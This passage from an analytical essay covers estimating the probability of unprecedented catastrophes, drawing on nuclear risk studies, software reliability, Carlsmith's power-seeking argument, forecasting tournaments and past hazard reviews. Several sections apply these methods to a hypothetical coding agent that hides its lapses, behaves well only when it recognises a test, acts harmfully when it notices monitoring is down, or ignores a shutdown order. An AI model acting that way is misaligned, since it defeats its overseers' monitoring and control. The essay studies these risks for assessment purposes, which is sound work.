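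If the company installs a new model, the 3,000 tasks belong to a different system, and *n* goes back to zero unless the company can show that nothing relevant has changed. New permissions have much the same effect. If an agent couldn't edit the logs last month, the tasks it completed then are no evidence that it will leave the logs alone now that it can edit them.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that no failure has gone undetected. This is a problem in a deception scenario, because an agent that can hide its lapses will have a clean record whether or not it is safe. Similarly, if an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

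An analyst can use Bayesian statistics to estimate more directly how likely a lockout is on the next task, given the record. The analyst must first state a belief about the rate, known as the prior. One convenient form of prior treats this belief as imaginary data, with *a* failures and *b* successes. After *n* tasks without a failure, the expected chance of a failure on the next one is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

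An optimist starts with one imaginary failure in 100,000 tasks, and a sceptic starts with one in 100. After a month of 3,000 tasks without a failure, the optimist's estimate is one in 103,000 and the sceptic's is one in 3,100. The month changed the sceptic's estimate far more than the optimist's, but the two still differ by a factor of 33.

Statisticians have proposed several priors meant to express no opinion, and they give conflicting answers. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the estimated chance of failure is one in 3,002. With both equal to one half, it is one in 6,002. With both close to zero, it falls almost to zero after a single clean task. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever relevant information exists, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. This is good advice for a surgeon who knows how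 similar operations have gone, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent because people disagree about which past systems are similar enough to count.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If the analyst starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free ones is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of surviving another thousand. To conclude from the same test that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, an engineer needs a strong prior. In one of the paper's examples, the engineer must have put that chance at 46% before the test.

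They apply similar reasoning to a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the analyst began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had released ten models without losing control of any could therefore claim a 1 in 12 chance of losing control of the next. Even that estimate depends on the eleventh model resembling the first ten, and companies usually build a new model to be more capable.

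### Building a disaster out of commoner failures

Even if a disaster has never happened, the failures that would have to combine to cause it may be fairly common, so engineers can use evidence about those failures to estimate its probability. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. Engineers then draw a fault tree for each safeguard to find how likely it is to fail. A probabilistic risk assessment combines such probabilities to estimate how likely a disaster is, and often how severe it would be.

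Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core would melt, even if none ever has, by combining the probabilities of the failures that would cause it. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the fuel then melts unless the emergency cooling works. The emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, if a valve sticks, or if an operator switches it off by mistake. Each pump fails one time in 20, so if they fail independently, both fail one time in 400. The valve sticks one time in 200, and the operator makes the mistake one time in 400. Adding these small chances gives about a one in 100 chance that the emergency cooling fails. Multiplying that by the chance of a broken pipe gives one melted core in 100,000 reactor-years.

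Before anyone calculated such a probability for real reactors, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The commission put the accident's probability at around one in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

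The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published a much more serious attempt in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often the systems along those paths would fail. The fault trees used data on pumps, pipes and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. The team then calculated the consequences for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

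The team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At the time, commercial reactors of the types it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. Applied to that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 67 per reactor per year, about 300 times the team's estimate. Nearly all the support for the lower figure therefore came from the event and fault trees.

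Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The NRC's history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure they had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. It also stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

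Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its core melted. The accident revived the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to small leaks of coolant and to operator error. The trees had been useful for finding weak points even though the final number was doubtful.

The nuclear industry's research institute also defended the number. Its report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The later record is a little worse. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, counts severe accidents at five commercial reactors in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's figure would predict fewer than one. Five accidents is a rate of about one per 3,000 reactor-years,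 nearly seven times his estimate. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima in Japan and melted down after the same tsunami. Those three could be counted as one accident, which would make the total three, or four times the estimate.

The comparison is rough because three accidents are too few to establish a rate, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was of a type the team had not studied. Still, an estimate within a factor of ten is respectable, given that it was made before any commercial reactor of these types had melted its fuel. It would have been accurate enough for deciding whether reactors needed better emergency cooling, but not for reassuring the public by comparing the risk to that of meteorites.

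Fukushima illustrates the most common way these calculations go wrong. Multiplying the chances of two failures is valid only if the failures are independent. In the invented reactor, suppose one in five of each pump's failures is caused by losing the power supply that both pumps share. Both pumps then fail together more than one time in 100, instead of one in 400, and the chance of a melted core nearly doubles. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and adding a third pump on the same supply would do little to prevent it.

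A tree can also be incomplete, and any accident that nobody thought of is in effect given a probability of zero. Rasmussen's team admitted they could not prove their list of accidents complete, but they had a decent argument that it was close, because a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel and physicists knew what could melt it. Experience still added to the list. In its later assessment of five plants, the NRC mentions leaking pump seals and dependencies between systems that engineers had not fully recognised in 1975, and recommends caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per year. It also mentions newly discovered ways of recovering from an accident, so omissions can make the estimate too high as well as too low.

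An engineer could draw a tree for the coding agent in which the agent attempts a harmful change, the monitoring misses it, and nobody stops the agent in time. The company can estimate the probabilities of the last two steps by planting harmless changes and timing the response. If a step has no recorded failures, the engineer could use the rule of three to put an upper bound on its probability, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. Dependence between steps can instead make the estimate too low. If the agent attempts a harmful change only when it notices that the monitoring is down, multiplying the probabilities of those two steps will badly understate the danger. The hardest number to find is the rate at which the agent attempts harmful changes, which is the first step in the tree.

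### Why software has no table of failure rates

Software failures come from design flaws, not wear, so an engineer can't look up a rate for them as they could for a valve that sticks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain that a program seems to fail at random only because the inputs that expose its faults arrive at random. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert a rate from one pattern of use to another. If the coding agent rarely caused trouble at a software company, a hospital could conclude very little about how often it would cause trouble there.

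The remaining option is to test the actual program under the conditions in which people will use it. The aircraft target is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets this target takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ladkin and Littlewood put the figure for 99% confidence at 4.6 billion hours.

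The two 1993 papers reach the same conclusion by different calculations. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours of operation without a failure to have a 50% chance of another billion. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and find that a system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure.

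Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one, so failure-free hours from before the fix are only weak evidence that the changed program is reliable. Retraining a model to remove an unwanted behaviour is a fix of this kind, and developers know less than an ordinary programmer does about what else they have changed.

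Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in a million runs, with one run per second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two will be wrong together in a given hour is about one in 100 million, but if they do not, it could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each handled a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers get the same ones wrong.

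Testing may not reveal the problem either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A team could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failures, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. It would then think the system more than 300 times safer than it is. An AI company that uses one model to check another's work relies on the same assumption, which is less likely to hold if both models learned from much the same data.

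These results show that testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability, but it can demonstrate more modest levels. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible if the system can be tested quickly, and the plant gets the rest of its safety from separate protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one worthwhile case, though not in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

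The company could try this with the coding agent's shutdown order. One failure in 10,000 is also the limit at the strictest level of the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. An automated test could issue 30,000 shutdown orders in varied conditions on isolated machines. The result would be useful, but it would apply only to the model and permissions tested, and only if the agent responded to test orders as it would to real ones.

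The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, because its writers trusted no method of estimating them. It relies instead on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini think provides far less assurance than is needed.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Any small probability depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two with a standard formula:

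P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). The reader wants P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe, which also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. Adding the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, about one in a billion, barely changes the total. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

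One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all applied as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between four and eight megatons. They knew the relevant physics and understood the stakes, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

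A flaw in a middling estimate could equally well mean that the true risk is higher or lower, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error raises it. For the same reason, a person who argues that catastrophe is 99.9% certain should expect errors to bring the figure down. For a figure like Rasmussen's one in 20,000, the correction is small. If the study had one chance in 100 of a serious flaw, and a flawed study meant a core-melt rate of one in 1,000, the total would rise by only about a fifth.

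The formula is useful for showing that a tiny probability estimate is unreliable, but less useful for producing a better one. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is very hard to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini describe the cautious choice, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. In the example, this raises the answer from one in a million to one in 1,000 without any new evidence. Independent arguments are a better remedy, because a mistake in one need not affect the others. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a team of critics challenge the team that wrote the assessment, and checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents.

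### Records that only survivors can keep

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years without going extinct. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of extinction of one in 100,000 per year. Almost none of those years included advanced technology, so the bound does not apply to risks from new machines. A subtler problem is that nobody could do the calculation if humans had gone extinct.

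Suppose the laws of nature either make every inhabited planet safe or give each one a 1% chance of destruction every year, and nobody knows which. Of a million planets in the dangerous universe, about 6,600 would still be there after 500 years. Their inhabitants would all look back on 500 years without a disaster, just as everyone does in the safe universe. Since observers would see a clean record in either case, they can't use that record alone to work out which universe they live in. An outside observer who had picked one planet at the start and watched it survive would have strong evidence that the universe is safe.

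Philosophers disagree about how much this bias weakens the evidence from our survival. A safe universe contains many more surviving observers than a dangerous one, so some philosophers argue that being alive is evidence that ours is safe, which would restore much of the reassurance the bias removes. Either way, the bias can affect real assessments. Ord and colleagues recount that a particle collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that its safety argument didn't account for the bias. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, which doesn't depend on Earth's survival in the same way.

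The bias matters only for events that leave no one to record them. Records of smaller accidents, such as an AI agent locking a company out of its servers for an afternoon, don't have this problem because the witnesses survive. For extinction caused by AI, correcting for the bias makes little difference so far because the record is so short. Even without the correction, three years without extinction would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual probability above 63%.

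## Probability estimates for AI catastrophe and the dispute over using them

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, so estimates rely largely on judgement. Some people break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each step, while others ask forecasters for the overall probability directly.

### Six premises multiplied

The best-known breakdown is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

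1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan strategically and are very good at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
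5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The result is sensitive to modest disagreements. Halving all six figures reduces it to below 0.1%, while moving each figure halfway to 100% raises it to 29%. But the breakdown does make the estimate easy to update. A reader who now takes the first two premises for granted can multiply the other four figures and get about 10%.

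Critics often complain that such chains produce estimates that are too low. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that the figure had been far too low. His mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent when they were correlated, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked.

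The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the first step happening is a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely. An analyst who estimates how likely each step is *given all the earlier ones* should get 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%.

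Multiplication is sound if the analyst raises the later figures enough, but this is hard to do by intuition. Carlsmith's figures were conditional, so the complaint applies to them only if he adjusted too little. Dependence between premises can also lower the later figures. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm governments, and an analyst who forgot this would set the probability of the fifth premise too high.

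A separate problem is that Carlsmith's chain leaves out some paths to catastrophe. It covers AI systems that seek power, but not an economy that people gradually become unable to steer even though no system seeks power. If his 5% estimate were right, the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI would be at least that high, but adding the missing paths would require judging their probabilities too.

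### Asking forecasters for the whole figure

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting and good at it, spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter at 0.25% or lower and a quarter at 12% or higher. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind but reject its numbers.

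Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. This suggests that more debate would not have resolved the disagreements, at least without new evidence.

The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. The same institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, and their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first, and points out that at least one of the two answers must be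 wrong by orders of magnitude. These respondents were not experts, so the experiment doesn't show that a specialist's estimate would move as far. In another survey that titotal describes, though, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

A third approach adapts the probabilistic risk assessments that engineers developed for reactors and spacecraft. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook that takes assessors through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can reach and what it could affect. For each, assessors write out a path from the system to a harm, then give the harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom covers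 anything rarer than one in a trillion.

Assessors estimate the likelihood of harm by multiplying the probabilities of conditional steps, for example that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Test results can provide partial evidence about individual steps, such as a finding that testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessors must write down their assumptions and reasons so that critics can see which step to dispute.

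Two of the workbook's rules bias the results in opposite directions. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the team keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. If their errors are random, a bigger team will tend to report a bigger risk. But the summary uses the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding up their risks. Ten independent scenarios with a one in 1,000 chance each have a combined chance of about one in 100, but the summary would show the same risk level as for a single scenario.

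Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible. They still think broad probability bands with written reasons are better than just calling a catastrophe "plausible". That seems right for comparing two designs of the same system, where the same assessors' biases may largely cancel out, but it is less convincing for estimating the absolute probability of a catastrophe.

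### What the method needs, and where it gets it

The French organisation SaferAI has applied this kind of modelling to cyberattacks by criminals and governments using AI, a risk with much better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

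Small changes compound in such a model. Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the expected damage more than doubles.

Murray and colleagues estimated each factor first without AI, from past attacks and expert review, and then with AI systems of different abilities, as measured by two sets of hacking tasks. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access, and estimated how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. This solves much of the correlation problem, but not all of it. In the example of the three steps towards catastrophe, conditioning only on the previous step gives 34% instead of the correct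 36.5%.

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts worked on only one model, ransomware against small businesses, because it required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the others, the researchers used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. It often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which pulled the averages down.

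On the one risk model that both the humans and the language model estimated, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will let experts find the particular estimate they disagree about.

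They also say the method works poorly for new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, the number of attackers and the number of attempts both start at zero, and any percentage increase leaves them at zero, so someone has to invent the starting figures.

Loss of control has this problem and others. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons why the same procedure breaks down there:

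- There is no established way to divide the path to loss of control into steps that anyone can quantify.
- The number of past catastrophes is zero.
- Tests of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they are able to do, are too immature to supply reliable inputs.

This isn't hostility to numbers in general, since Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both papers.

The three reasons are not equally strong. Anyone can divide loss of control into steps, as Carlsmith did. ATT&CK also has many reports that describe real attacks using its categories, but nobody has collected data under Carlsmith's six headings. The lack of past catastrophes would not by itself rule out an estimate, because Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count and used failure data for pumps and valves instead.

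For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be how often it attempts something harmful when it has the chance, so the third reason matters most. It may also be the first to weaken. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on several conditions that could lead to loss of control and multiplies the scores. Across models and scenarios, the result had a correlation of 0.57 with the risk observed in long simulations in contained environments. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the score accounts for about a third of the variation in observed risk. This is a promising way to compare models, but the score is not a frequency, so an analyst can't use it in a fault tree as they would a valve's failure rate.

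### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no existing estimate of extinction risk from AI is good enough to guide a government. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for this risk.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

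The second is to calculate the risk from a theory that people have reason to trust. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones using physics. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record of being right. A good record on elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that one can't tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on a standard scoring rule.

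That number assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the luck that affects both largely cancels out, and about 110,000 questions are enough. If the questions are all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to events that were really one in a million would be even easier to detect. By the rule of three, 300 independent questions of that kind with no event would be evidence against the 1% estimate. So it is possible to detect when a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events in general. The first objection still stands, because being good at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies may not make anyone good at forecasting extinction.

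Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also point to a common scoring rule that sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens. This last point is weaker than it looks, because forecasters can expect to score best under that rule by reporting the average of their beliefs. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure because the average is.

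### Replies

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, but in vaguer words. A minister who calls a risk "negligible" might mean one in 100 or one in a million. Planners also have to think about nuclear escalation, which, like AI catastrophe, has almost no comparable past cases.

Giving probabilities can commit people to checkable predictions even when nobody can check the main forecast. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at one in a million, but they agree that any such catastrophe would come after a major AI-run attack on a power grid. The first thinks such an attack has an 80% chance, and the second 1%. If it happens, the first should raise the estimate of catastrophe to 12.5% and the second to one in 10,000. The second estimate rises a hundredfold because that person thought the attack so unlikely.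 The two would still differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the exercise makes their disagreement clearer without settling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether that record is much help in judging forecasts of extinction.

A reader who commented on their essay argued that if the lack of a reference class undermines the experts' estimate of 3%, it also undermines the superforecasters' 0.38% and a critic's one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say nobody should take any of the tournament's numbers too seriously. But they also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This is a claim about which of two risks is larger, and they leave the argument for it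 to a later essay.

They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify their position, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Who must do so also depends on which decision comes first. When a manufacturer wants to fly a new aircraft, for example, the regulator expects the manufacturer to show that the aircraft is safe.

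Another commenter raised what may be the most practical difficulty with these forecasts. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk. With asteroids, one can ask what would happen if nobody did anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecast of 3% already includes the safety work the forecaster expects, so a minister can't use it to judge what more of that work would achieve.

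### Numbers and hazards

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are arguing against the use of probabilities in public policy. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they allow that it may help companies. Their argument doesn't affect the analysis of the coding agent. If the operators can't stop the agent in time, the company has a hazard regardless of anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Carlucci and colleagues did their hazard analysis after rejecting quantification.

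The objection affects what people can do with a list of hazards. Without defensible probabilities, a regulator can't show that a model falls below a risk threshold stated as expected deaths per year, and a company can't rank a lockout against a data leak by expected loss.

It also applies to some of the causal stories themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation rather than models. One was that AI might take over critical systems by persuading their operators. Another was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. An engineer can analyse the first by asking which operators an AI system can contact, what they can authorise, and whether a second person has to agree. The second names no operator, no command and no way for an AI system to cool the planet, so an engineer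 has nothing to analyse even if the probability is left out.

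## How other fields analysed hazards without precedent

People who want engineers to analyse AI catastrophe often reply to critics that other fields routinely study disasters before they happen. The best-known examples relied on quite different kinds of evidence, some of which are unavailable for AI.

| Feared event | What the conclusion rested on | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere | A physical bound | Tested the bomb |
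| A particle collider creates something that destroys the Earth | Theory and a natural experiment | Ran the colliders |
| Buried nuclear waste reaches people thousands of years from now | A model of known processes | Opened one US site and gave up on another |
| Organisms from the Moon or Mars harm life on Earth | Expert judgement | Quarantined the first lunar crews and samples |
| Bacteria with transplanted genes spread disease | Expert judgement | Paused, then used containment and relaxed it in stages |
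| Mirror bacteria escape and multiply | Known biology, with no organism to test | Called for a halt; the US barred federal funding |

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, the energy released might start the same reaction in the surrounding air and spread it around the planet. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute." He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

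Teller worked through the problem again with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy through radiation from its electrons, which escapes easily through transparent air. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Their 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

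The margin was narrowest at the most dangerous temperature, where energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb being considered at the time could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a fireball that large, collisions between light and electrons would remove even more energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They finished the report a year after the first bomb test, so the people who approved the test had to rely on earlier calculations.

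Governments later exploded hundreds of nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, some more than a thousand times as powerful as the first, without igniting it.

In March 1954 Los Alamos, which produced this analysis, tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

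Ord and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the designers left out the contribution of lithium-7, one form of lithium. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They accept that the designers' treatment of lithium-7 was crude. Between March and July 1954, physicists' estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos simulated the test with its modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and Livermore's own codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws, perhaps in the calculations of how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

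This makes Castle Bravo a more worrying example than it is in the usual account. A checklist might catch a missing reaction next time, but it is hard to guard against a mistake that experts still can't identify 70 years later. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as predicted. An error that large in the ignition calculation would have eliminated the margin of 1.6, and the case for safety would have depended on the other two arguments.

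But the two calculations had different purposes. The bomb's designers wanted the most accurate estimate of its yield, so their errors could go either way. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only needed to show that one rate was below another, so they could make every doubtful assumption pessimistic. This makes a bound easier to trust than a prediction, as long as those assumptions outweigh any errors.

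### Experiments that nature has already run

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that this was not credible, but added that the machine might produce "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers were soon asking whether the collider was safe.

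A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. People feared that one would absorb ordinary matter and convert it, growing until it consumed the Earth. This would require several unlikely conditions. According to a list quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), strangelets would have to exist, hold together fairly well and have a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. The collider would also have to be able to make them.

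Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine whether its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could cause a catastrophe. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe et al., 1999), concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed scenarios. It also used the Moon as a natural experiment, since cosmic rays have hit it for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it.

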